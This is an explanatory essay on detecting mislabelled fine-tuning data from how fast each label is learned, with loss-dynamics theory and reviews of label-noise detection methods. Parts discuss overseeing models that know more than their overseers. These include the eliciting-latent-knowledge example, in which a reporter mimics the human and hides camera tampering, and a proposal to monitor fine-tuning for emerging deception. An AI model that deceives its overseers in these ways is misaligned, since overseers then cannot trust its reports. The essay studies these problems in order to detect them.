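# Learning speed as evidence that training labels contradict what a model believes

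## Labels, model beliefs and the question of conflict

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts ordinary text well. The model learns many facts in the process. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it further on a much smaller set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the output they want. That output is the label, and the person, weaker model or automated grader that supplies it is the overseer.

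Overseers make mistakes when labelling training data, and some may falsify labels on purpose. A pretrained model already favours an answer to many of the questions in its training set, so some of the wrong labels will contradict something it represents as true. These labels might be found by measuring how quickly the model learns each label and rechecking the ones it learns slowly. The detection methods come mostly from research on mislabelled data that did not aim to catch mistaken or dishonest overseers of AI systems, so their usefulness for that purpose is largely an inference.

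### One label, one step

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, and the correct answer is Volvo Buses, or just Volvo. But BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the model gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012.

Suppose an overseer now supplies the label "Volvo". Fine-tuning scores the mismatch with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

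loss = −ln p(label | question)

For "Volvo" that comes to 4.42. Had the label been "BMW", the loss would have been 0.27, and a label to which the model gives probability 1 has a loss of zero. (For a label several tokens long, the losses on the tokens add up, and most training code then averages them.)

The training program next computes the gradient, which records how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

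new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Each such update is a gradient step, which in practice averages over a batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Over several epochs, the probability of "Volvo" might rise from 0.012 to 0.2 and then 0.9, while the loss falls from 4.42 to 1.61 to 0.11. This sequence of losses is the example's loss trajectory. The example's learning time is the earliest point from which the model always gives the label.

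A high starting loss does not by itself mean that a contradicted label will be learned late. If we treat the answers as single choices, the gradient on the raw score of the labelled answer is its probability minus one, which is −0.988 for "Volvo" and would be −0.239 for "BMW". The contradicted label has further to go, but its gradient is also larger in magnitude. Any delay beyond that must have another cause, such as the way its gradient combines with those from the other examples.

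### What a belief is, and how to measure one

Here, a model's belief means the answer it favours before training on the label. The word does not imply consciousness, but it still needs some justification, because if the model's answer changed with the phrasing of the question, there would be no belief for a label to contradict.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict their responses. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and gave models 16 different prompts about each case. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the held-out responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with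 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. "Belief" is therefore a decent description of strong models but a looser one of small, old models like GPT-2, which matters when the evidence comes from them.

The most direct measure of a model's belief is the probability it gives to an answer. For a yes-or-no question, *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This is only approximate, since some of the model's probability goes to evasions and other wordings. For multiple choice, researchers can use the probabilities of the option letters. A model may favour a letter regardless of the answer it stands for, so *BayesBench* (2026) runs each question twice with the options swapped and averages the results.

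A cruder alternative to measuring answer probabilities is to sample the model's answer many times and count how often each answer appears. The two methods usually agree. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared them across 72 combinations of model, training stage, training method and type of claim, and found a correlation of 0.974. The choice can still matter in a particular case. On claims about fictional entities, one method of implanting beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B trailed another by 33.8 percentage points according to answer probabilities, but by only 15.8 according to sampling.

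Researchers can also prompt the model to state the probability that its answer is correct. In the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Gekhman and colleagues got poor results from stated probabilities in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and preferred to show the model a candidate answer and measure the probability it assigned to "True". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that researchers need to recalibrate this number, P(True), on questions with known answers before they can treat it as the probability that an answer is correct.

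Probes go inside the network. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the model's internal activations. On the Volvo question the measures come apart badly:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
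| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | near 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | near 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | near 0 | near 0 | 0.002 |

Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. The "Volvo Buses" example has eight such pairs. The answer probability ranks three of them correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight, even though the model never gave "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe beat every output-based measure by 40% on average, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

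Such results could mean that the model "really" believes what the probe detects and outputs something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for this in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and mostly found other explanations. Often the output was confident where the probe was unsure, or the probe did better on some questions and the output on others. Only one of three datasets had a significant number of cases where both were confident but the probe was right and the output was wrong. Probes also have an advantage because they learn from many labelled answers while the model gets none. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its outputs were more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

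Sometimes a model has no single belief about a question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained four models on pairs of conflicting facts. After training, GPT-2 XL gave the two rival answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and across paraphrases of a question it produced both answers in 48% of cases. The other three models did so in over 65% of cases. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) hypothesizes that model beliefs, where they exist, arise from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes disagree. If that's right, the conflict between a label and a belief is a matter of degree.

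The answer probability is especially relevant to learning speed, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities. A label of "Volvo Buses" would start with a very high loss even though the probe favours it. The starting loss can't settle whether the hidden information would then make that label quicker to learn than an equally improbable falsehood, which is still an open empirical question.

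### Agreement, novelty and two kinds of contradiction

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, sort the facts that a model meets in training into familiar, novel and dissonant. For the purpose of checking an overseer, "dissonant" is too coarse, since either the label or the model may be the one in the wrong. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) makes the corresponding distinction for information in a prompt, which may be misleading where the model is right or accurate where the model is out of date. Carried over to training labels, that gives four cases:

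- The label agrees with the belief. The model favours French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, and the label is "French".
- The label is novel. It gives "Sylvan" as the mother tongue of Sylvan Myrthil, a person Clemente and colleagues made up, and the model favours no answer.
- The label contradicts a true belief. It gives Darrieux's mother tongue as English.
- The label contradicts a false belief. It gives "Volvo" for the B58, where the model favours "BMW".

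Much of the value of fine-tuning comes from the overseer correcting the model's false beliefs, but a label that contradicts a true belief is an error worth catching. The loss does not distinguish these cases, because in both the model starts by giving most of its probability to something other than the label. Even a perfect detector of conflict would therefore not show whether the model or the overseer was right. Deciding that requires a separate estimate of how reliable each is on similar questions.

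A detector of conflict will not catch an error that the overseer and the model share. If the overseer also confuses the B58 with a BMW and labels it "BMW", the label is wrong, but the loss is only 0.27 from the start because the label matches what the model believes.

### When the model knows more than the overseer

Labels that contradict a model's beliefs are mainly worth looking for when the model knows things that the person labelling its answers doesn't, because if overseers always knew more than their models, nearly all of these labels would be corrections. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the standard version of the problem of overseeing a model that knows things its overseers don't.

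In the SmartVault example, an AI operates a building full of sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. A predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show, and humans judge from the predicted footage whether the outcome is good. But some action sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally. The problem is how to extract this information. LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the follow-up work has appeared, still lists the problem as open on its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* topic page.

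The obvious approach is to add a second component, a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Humans label only situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would fit these labels. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into an answer, while the human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the footage would give. They agree in easy situations, but when the tampering is too clever for a human to notice, the direct translator reports it and the human simulator still answers that all is well.

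When every label is correct, the two reporters have the same loss, and it is unclear which of them training would produce. But if the overseer mislabels an example, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. Such errors therefore favour a model that predicts its overseer over one that reports what it knows.

Christiano and colleagues treat data errors as secondary because training could go wrong even without them, but an appendix to their report describes an early idea similar to the learning-speed one. They imagine needing a billion labels without a single error, and note that extreme care over every label could be unacceptably expensive. They suggest rechecking or discarding "overly surprising data". If a handful of examples shift training towards the human simulator, those examples should be influential outliers, and gradients or influence functions (estimates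 of how much one training example changes a model's behaviour elsewhere) might identify them. Christiano and colleagues report no experiment.

Surprise can reveal a wrong label only while the model still answers from its own beliefs about the world. Once a model has become good at simulating its human overseer, the overseer's predictable mistakes would be no harder for it to fit than the correct labels.

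In 2023, Roger Dearnaley proposed monitoring fine-tuning for signs that a model is learning to deceive. Pretrained models have picked up deceitful behaviour from human writing, and Dearnaley argued that a model that became deceitful during fine-tuning would probably reuse those existing mechanisms instead of developing new ones. Researchers would first locate the parts of a pretrained model that are active when it continues a text deceitfully and inactive when it continues one honestly. They would then track those parts through repeated snapshots during fine-tuning. Activity there should fall. If it rose, Dearnaley advised abandoning the run and starting again, since editing the model might only teach it a less recognisable form of deceit. This method uses internal activations to detect a dishonest model, whereas learning speed would use losses on single examples to detect a mistaken or dishonest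 overseer. Both are based on the idea that the course of training may hold evidence that the finished model no longer shows.

A slowly learned label is evidence of conflict only if conflict makes slow learning more likely than the other causes of slow learning do. There is some evidence that conflict slows learning. Clemente and colleagues report that with full fine-tuning, where every weight can change, their models (two sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-J) needed twice as many epochs to learn facts that contradicted existing knowledge as to learn facts that didn't. But labels can also be learned slowly because the question is hard or unusual, and a factor of two measured on short factual statements doesn't measure how often that is the reason in a mixed training set.

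## Why a contradicted label is usually learned late, and when the order reverses

When no other example interferes, the larger gradient of a contradicted label nearly makes up for its lower starting probability. The long delays researchers observe come mostly from the other examples in the training set.

### One label on its own

Networks that choose among answers usually end in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. As in the Volvo example, the gradient on the labelled answer's score is that answer's probability minus one, and the gradient on any other answer's score is that answer's probability.

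As an illustration, suppose a question has only two possible answers and the network trains on nothing else. Write p for the probability of the label and m for its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are zero when p is 0.5 and negative when the model favours the other answer. The push on m is proportional to 1 − p, which is the same as 1 / (1 + e^m). If we let training run continuously and treat the network's sensitivity to its weights as fixed, then

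dm/dt = k / (1 + e^m)

where k combines the learning rate with that sensitivity. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^m and integrating gives

m + e^m = kt + constant

So m + e^m increases linearly with time, and the time between two probabilities is the difference between their values of m + e^m, divided by k. For example, going from 0.5 to 0.9 raises m from 0 to 2.2 and e^m from 1 to 9, which takes 10.2 units of time, where one unit is 1/k.

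| Starting probability of the label | Time to reach 0.5 | Time to reach 0.9 | Time to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.2 | 102.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13.3 | 105.7 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 15.8 | 108.2 |

A contradicted label that starts at a probability of 0.01 has more than six times the loss of a label that starts at 0.5, but it takes only about 50% longer to reach 0.9. Its log-odds rise at nearly full speed while it is improbable, then more slowly once the model favours it. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 10.2 units of time for both labels. The relative delay therefore depends on the threshold we choose. At 0.99, the contradicted label takes only 5% longer. At 0.5, where the model begins to favour a label, the contradicted label takes 5.6 units to arrive, while the other starts there.

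With only two answers, a novel label starts at 0.5. On an open-ended question it could start as low as a contradicted one, because the model spreads its probability over many answers. The model would then learn the contradicted label nearly twice as fast, if the scores can move independently. Each step raises the label's score and lowers its rivals' scores by the same total amount. If a single rival holds all the remaining probability, its score falls as much as the label's rises, so the gap between them closes nearly twice as fast as it would if a hundred rivals shared that probability and each score barely fell. So contradiction alone is a weak reason for a label to be learned late.

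### Similar examples with opposite labels

All the examples use the same weights, so a step on one example also changes the output on others. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, write the change in a network's output on one input as a sum over all the training examples. Each example contributes its own loss gradient, multiplied by a similarity kernel K. The kernel is large for two inputs when a weight change that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. For two possible answers, this becomes

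change in m_i ≈ learning rate × sum over j of K(i, j) × s_ij × (1 − p_j)

Here p_j is the probability the network gives to example j's label, and s_ij is +1 if examples i and j have the same label and −1 if they have opposite ones. The term for j = i is the isolated case from above. Similar examples with the same label speed up the fit to example i, and those with the opposite label slow it down. An example has a larger effect when it is more similar to i and when the network currently fits it worse. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) compares this to the analysis of forces in physics, with the gap between prediction and label acting as the force and similarity influencing its effect on another example.

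Suppose ten examples have the same label and an eleventh has the opposite label. Let K be 1 between each example and itself and 0.3 between any two different ones, and let every label start at probability 0.5. The eleventh example pushes its label's probability up with strength 0.5, but the other ten push it down with strength 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In a numerical solution, the probability falls to about 0.38 before it recovers. The ten reach 0.9 after about 4 units of time, while the eleventh takes about 26, compared with 10.2 when trained alone.

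The eleventh label stalls when its own push equals the opposing push from the other ten, which happens when 1 − p for that label is three times 1 − p for each of the others. After that, its probability can rise only as the errors on the other ten shrink. More similar inputs would delay the label further, and if all eleven inputs were identical to the network (K = 1 throughout), the network could never fit the eleventh label.

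In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) observed what they called "zig-zag" paths in both toy and real datasets. The network's predictions on a badly labelled example first move towards a better label and later turn towards the label in the training set.

### The evidence for the usual order

By 2017, researchers knew that deep networks could fit training sets with entirely random labels, which raised the question of whether networks memorise real data in the same way. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that networks learn real data differently. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts. On real data, the network got many examples right every time and others wrong every time. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty.

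They then replaced 20 to 80% of the training labels with random ones in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then declined as they fitted the random ones. The networks had first learned patterns that many examples shared.

In the mechanism that Chatterjee (2020) proposed in *Coherent Gradients*, the total gradient is the sum of the gradients from single examples, so the parts that many examples share add up while the parts peculiar to one example do not. If two examples each have two equally good directions for reducing their loss, and one direction is common to both, the sum contains the shared direction twice and each of the others once. For m examples with gradients of equal length, the squared length of the sum is m times that of a single gradient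 if the gradients are unrelated, but m² times if they are identical. The loss initially falls in proportion to that squared length, so a thousand examples with identical gradients reduce it a thousand times as fast as a thousand with unrelated gradients.

Chatterjee tested this on MNIST by shuffling the labels of 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the examples. In the mixed datasets, the network learned the untouched examples faster than the shuffled ones. At 25 and 50%, the untouched examples contributed most of the early drop in loss, and the shuffled ones contributed more once the network had fitted the rest. At 75%, the shuffled examples contributed more throughout because there were so many. These measurements used only 400 examples and 600 weights, and Chatterjee called a comparison of average contributions over the first ten steps "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

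A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. Chatterjee limited how far any single example could move a weight by clipping the most extreme gradients for that weight in each batch of 100 examples. With at least two examples clipped at each end, training accuracy never exceeded the share of labels that were correct, so the network apparently needs the parts of the gradient that examples don't share to fit wrong labels. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes a follow-up by Chatterjee and Zielinski that describes the general link between aligned gradients and good generalisation as "complicated", and adds that a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the gradient once the network has fitted the regular ones.

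Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that even a linear classifier learns correct labels before wrong ones. Their data form two clusters, one per class, with some fraction of the labels replaced by coin flips. At the start, the gap between prediction and label is about the same size for every example. Most labels are still correct, so the average gradient points in the right direction, and the classifier becomes more accurate even on the examples with wrong labels. As it fits the correct labels, their gaps shrink and those of the wrong labels grow, until the wrong labels dominate the gradient and the classifier memorises them all. The proof requires tight clusters and somewhat fewer input dimensions than examples. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped, a deep network also predicted the true class for many mislabelled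 images before it memorised their labels.

George and colleagues gave 15% of CIFAR-10 images a wrong label, and the loss on those labels rose at first, as it does for the eleventh example above. They also trained a version of the network whose kernel stayed nearly constant. That version began to memorise the wrong labels when its loss on the correct ones was still 1.5, while the ordinary network didn't begin until that loss had fallen to 1.25. An ordinary network's kernel changes as it learns, and in these experiments the change strengthened the network's tendency to learn easy examples first.

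A network can learn wrong labels late even when they outnumber the correct ones. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained networks on MNIST in batches of 256 images, with wrong labels drawn evenly from the other nine digits. With 80% of the labels wrong, after five epochs the network predicted the true digit for 83% of the mislabelled images and the wrong label for at most 3%. It began memorising the wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12 and was halfway through around epochs 18 to 23. The correct label was still the most common one among similar images, because 20% of each digit's images had it and only about 9% had each of the nine wrong labels.

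When Baygorrea and Gomes made every label wrong, the only pattern in the labels of similar images was that the true digit never appeared. The network learned that pattern, and its accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. So a network first learns the pattern in the labels of similar examples, whether or not that pattern is true.

How long a network takes to fit wrong labels depends on how strongly it links different inputs. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the kernel has two parts. One links different inputs and lets the model learn the shared rule, while the other links each input only to itself and lets the model fit random labels. In the equation above, a stronger link from an input to itself increases the push from the example's own label relative to the push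 against it.

According to their analysis, late memorisation also does not always damage what the network learned earlier. Depending on the balance between the two parts, accuracy on new inputs either peaks before the model has fitted every label or improves until the end. They found the second pattern in large convolutional networks trained to tell cats from dogs, where 20% of the training images were cars with random labels. These networks were most accurate on new cats and dogs after fitting all the random labels.

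### Wrong labels that a network fits first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Each number has its own input, so the network starts with no information about which numbers are close together. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums and replaced a fraction of those sums' labels with random wrong answers. Each update averaged over the whole training set (full-batch training).

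Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. The difference in speed was moderate, but it appeared in small and large networks and with four different optimisers (procedures for turning gradients into weight changes). The wrong labels had a greater lead when there were fewer of them.

To explain this, Liu and Lu compare how much one update reduces the loss per example in each group. Let g_clean and g_wrong be the summed gradients of the correctly and wrongly labelled examples. To first order, the reductions are proportional to

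s_clean = (|g_clean|² + g_clean · g_wrong) / number of clean examples

s_wrong = (|g_wrong|² + g_clean · g_wrong) / number of wrong examples

Liu and Lu found that at the beginning of training, g_clean · g_wrong was negative, so the clean and wrong groups partly opposed each other. But s_clean and s_wrong were both positive, so each update helped both groups. They argue that because the wrong labels are few, each can receive a larger push, which would also explain why the wrong labels' lead grows as the noise ratio falls.

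But the small number of wrong labels can't fully explain why they are learned faster. The negative product appears in both formulas, and dividing it by a smaller number means it slows the learning of each wrong label more. The wrong labels can be learned faster only if |g_wrong|², divided by the number of wrong examples, is larger than the same quantity for the clean ones. If the examples' gradients have similar lengths, the clean examples must reinforce each other less, or cancel each other more, than the wrong ones do.

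The structure of modular addition is a plausible reason, although this is an inference that Liu and Lu did not test. If we fix the first number, the 113 possible second numbers all give different correct answers. Before the network has found the rule, it can relate two sums only through a number they share. Correctly labelled sums that share a number always have different labels, while randomly labelled ones sometimes have the same label. Each correctly labelled sum therefore starts out like the eleventh example, surrounded by similar inputs with conflicting labels.

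Liu and Lu also report the reversal on MNIST, but the evidence there is much weaker. They trained a three-layer network with 5 or 20% of the labels wrong and measured how often its prediction matched the label:

| Share of wrong labels | Epoch | Accuracy on wrong labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10.87% | 2.86% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.47% | 46.29% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.75% | 2.89% |
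| 20% | 2 | 5.71% | 48.09% |

A network will match some wrong labels by accident, even if it has memorised none. Baygorrea and Gomes correct for this by calculating how often the predictions would match if they did not depend on which examples had wrong labels. Suppose the network predicts the true digit for 2.86% of images and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits. It would match (1 − 0.0286) / 9, or 10.8%, of the wrong labels by chance, which is almost exactly what Liu and Lu measured. The same calculation for the second epoch gives 6.0% and 5.8%, and the measured values were 6.47% and 5.71%.

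So the MNIST results look like those of a network that had memorised hardly any wrong labels. The gap in the first epoch, which is a single update in full-batch training, comes from unusually low accuracy on the correct labels. The modular addition result doesn't have this problem, because the chance of matching a wrong label by accident is below 1% there, and the larger networks went on to fit all the wrong labels.

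The networks learned the rule even though they fit the wrong labels early. One known solution to modular addition uses weights that rise and fall like waves as the input number increases. Liu and Lu split each hidden neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and discarded all but the strongest. In networks trained with 80% wrong labels, this raised accuracy on new sums to nearly 100%, although the output was heavily corrupted before filtering. The discarded waves accounted for most of the networks' fit to the wrong labels.

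The filter also partly worked on a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final layer reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8%. But the method depends on knowing in advance that the correct solution consists of waves. When Liu and Lu instead tried to pick out whole neurons that carried the rule, accuracy improved much less.

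### When to expect each order

Liu and Lu expect the reversal to weaken or disappear in small-batch training. Each batch contains different wrong labels, and a step that helps fit those in one batch generally doesn't help fit those in the next. In full-batch training, the same wrong labels contribute to every update.

However, full-batch training is not enough to cause the reversal. The linear classifier in the 2020 proof was also trained on the full batch, and it learned the correct pattern first. So did a two-layer convolutional network in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), which initially learned the shared signal faster than it memorised. The more important difference is probably whether inputs that the untrained network represents similarly tend to share a label. This is true of images of the same digit but not of sums that share a number.

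A model should learn a contradicted label late when the training set contains many examples that the model treats as similar, most of those examples have labels that conflict with it, and any errors among them are scattered. If the errors follow a rule, they can reinforce each other, and the model may learn them early. In full-batch training, the model can also learn wrong labels first when the correct labels initially do little to reinforce each other.

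Correct labels can be learned late for the same reasons as wrong ones. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur examined the layer at which an image network settles on its final prediction. Predictions learned late in training tended to settle in late layers, and the images whose predictions settled last were mislabelled, visually confusing or both.

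Most of this evidence comes from networks that started with random weights. A pretrained language model already fits many of the examples that would oppose a contradicted label, which weakens their opposition. If the ten similar labels in the eleven-example case start at 0.99 and the contradicted one at 0.01, the opposition starts at only 10 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.03, against a push of 0.99 from the contradicted label itself. That label becomes the favoured answer after about 6.1 units of time, hardly later than the 5.6 it would need alone. Learning it also lowers the other ten to about 0.97, which strengthens their opposition. The contradicted label therefore takes about 23 units to reach 0.9, compared with 15.8 alone. In a pretrained model, opposition from similar examples might mainly delay the model's becoming confident in the label, with much less effect on when it first gives that label.

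The equation behind this illustration is only an approximation for language models. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) applies the same kind of update to fine-tuning, using the kernel from the start of training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel changes during fine-tuning but its directional structure stays stable, which makes the starting kernel a reasonable guide. Multi-token answers complicate the analysis further, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses only the first token of each response.

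The sum in the equation also runs only over examples in the current training set. Pretraining text shaped the model's belief and its kernel, but it contributes no gradients during fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning set contained other questions about buses and their makers, their gradients would oppose a false label about the Volvo B58. If the other examples were all unrelated, the label would behave much like an isolated one, and the model could learn it with only a modest delay even though it contradicts something the model represents as true.

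## Detecting suspect labels from the course of the loss

Even a modest delay might show up in a record of how the loss on each example changed during training. Methods for finding mislabelled examples this way follow roughly the same steps. They train a model on the given labels, record its output on every example at regular intervals, condense each record into a score, and flag the examples whose scores pass a threshold.

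The methods differ mainly in how they score each example. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) sorts them by how they measure the disagreement between output and label at one point in training, how they combine those measurements over the run, and whether the model has trained on the example it is scoring. One method in the benchmark, Late Stopping, counts the epochs until the model first predicts the label, which is close to learning time. Most of the others average their measurements over many epochs because a single measurement is noisy.

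### The mean and spread of a label's probability

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, for five or six epochs on each of four language datasets. At the end of each epoch e they recorded p_e, the probability that the model gave to an example's label. They summarised the E readings by their mean, which they call confidence, and their standard deviation, which they call variability:

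confidence = (p_1 + … + p_E) / E

variability = √( [(p_1 − confidence)² + … + (p_E − confidence)²] / E )

A plot of every example by these two numbers is a data map. Here are three invented examples over five epochs:

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Mean | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
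| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

The model learns A almost at once, memorises B late, and repeatedly learns and forgets C. Over the course of training, the probability of B's label has the lowest mean and the highest deviation. Someone who looked only at the finished model would suspect C instead, because by then B's label has a probability of 0.80 and seems settled.

Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with high confidence and low variability easy to learn, those with low values of both hard to learn, and those with high variability ambiguous. They found many labelling errors in the hard-to-learn region. After three epochs, B had a mean of 0.09 and a deviation of 0.04, which would have put it in that region. After five epochs, its deviation was too high for it to be there. Five more epochs at 0.95 would raise its mean to 0.62. So a late-memorised label's place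 on the map depends heavily on when training stops.

One of the four datasets was WinoGrande, in which the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options. In one hard-to-learn item, Amy's handwriting was meticulous and Cynthia's was often sloppy because one of them was careless, but the labeled answer is Amy.

To test whether such items tend to be mislabeled, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of the training set, choosing items the model had learned easily, and trained again. The flipped items' confidence scores fell, and their variability rose somewhat. A linear classifier using only the confidence score then separated flipped items from untouched ones perfectly on a similar test set. Using only variability, its F1 score (which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of errors it finds) was only 70%.

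On the original labels, this classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande items. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, it flagged about 15,000 of 500,000. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande items to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. For SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%.

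The classifier seems to have missed nearly all the doubtful labels in WinoGrande. Swayamdipta and colleagues found the small number of flags encouraging, since most labels should be right, but if 13% of the unflagged items are doubtful, the classifier missed more than 5,000 and caught about 20. This estimate is rough, because it comes from about 50 unflagged items and counts ambiguous items as well as mislabeled ones. The classifier probably missed so many because it was trained on labels flipped on the easiest items, where a wrong label stands out most.

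### The margin over the strongest rival

The label's probability does not show where the rest of the probability went. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use a score that does. At each epoch t they take the margin M_t, which is the network's raw score for the label minus its highest raw score for any other class, and then average over the T epochs:

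AUM = (M_1 + … + M_T) / T

In their example, a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog". Correctly labelled birds keep the photograph's score for "bird" above its score for "dog" for most of the run, so its area under the margin is negative. If there are only two possible answers, the three examples in the table have areas of 2.06 for A, −1.23 for B and 0.16 for C.

The margin could help distinguish contradicted labels from novel ones, which the loss alone does not do. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the label's probability to its strongest rival's. A label with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 however the model distributes the remaining probability. The margin, however, is −4.5 if a single rival gets 0.90, and zero if 99 rivals share the remainder evenly. This difference follows from the definitions, but Pleiss and colleagues did not test whether it separates the two kinds of label,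 since they trained image networks that had no earlier beliefs to contradict.

Averaging over epochs helps distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones. When Pleiss and colleagues plotted the raw margins of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled image, the two lines crossed several times, but their running averages separated after the first few epochs. In the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, the most reliable score was the margin calculated from probabilities averaged over all epochs. However, no method was best in every case, and the benchmark covered images and tabular data but not text.

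A ranking still needs a cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues get one by planting examples that are certain to be mislabelled:

1. Pick N/(c + 1) examples at random, where N is the size of the training set and c the number of classes. For 45,000 images in ten classes, that is about 4,090.
2. Give them all a label for an extra class that doesn't exist.
3. Train until just before the first planned drop in the learning rate, recording the margin of every example.
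4. Find the area under the margin that 99% of the planted examples fall below.
5. Flag every other example at or below that value.

The planted examples are assigned to an extra class because a random label from the existing classes might accidentally correct an error. The network can fit the planted labels only by memorising them, so their scores show what an unsupported label looks like in that dataset. Training stops early to keep the network from memorising everything. A second run with different planted examples checks the ones used in the first.

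When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were replaced at random, removing the flagged images cut the error on new images from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% the network reached with only correct labels. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with carefully checked labels, the method flagged 2.7% of the images, and removing them didn't help. The method also missed many errors when 30 or 40% of each class had the same wrong label.

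The threshold marks labels that a model can fit only by memorising. When a language model is fine-tuned, these may include correct labels about unfamiliar people, so planted examples would probably catch novel labels along with contradicted ones. Pleiss and colleagues found that networks of different designs ranked the examples almost identically (a rank correlation of 98%), and took this to mean that the score depends on the dataset more than on the model. That is useful for cleaning a dataset but less so for finding out what a particular model believes, because two models with different knowledge ought to disagree about which labels are suspect. Swayamdipta and colleagues did see some items change region when they changed the model.

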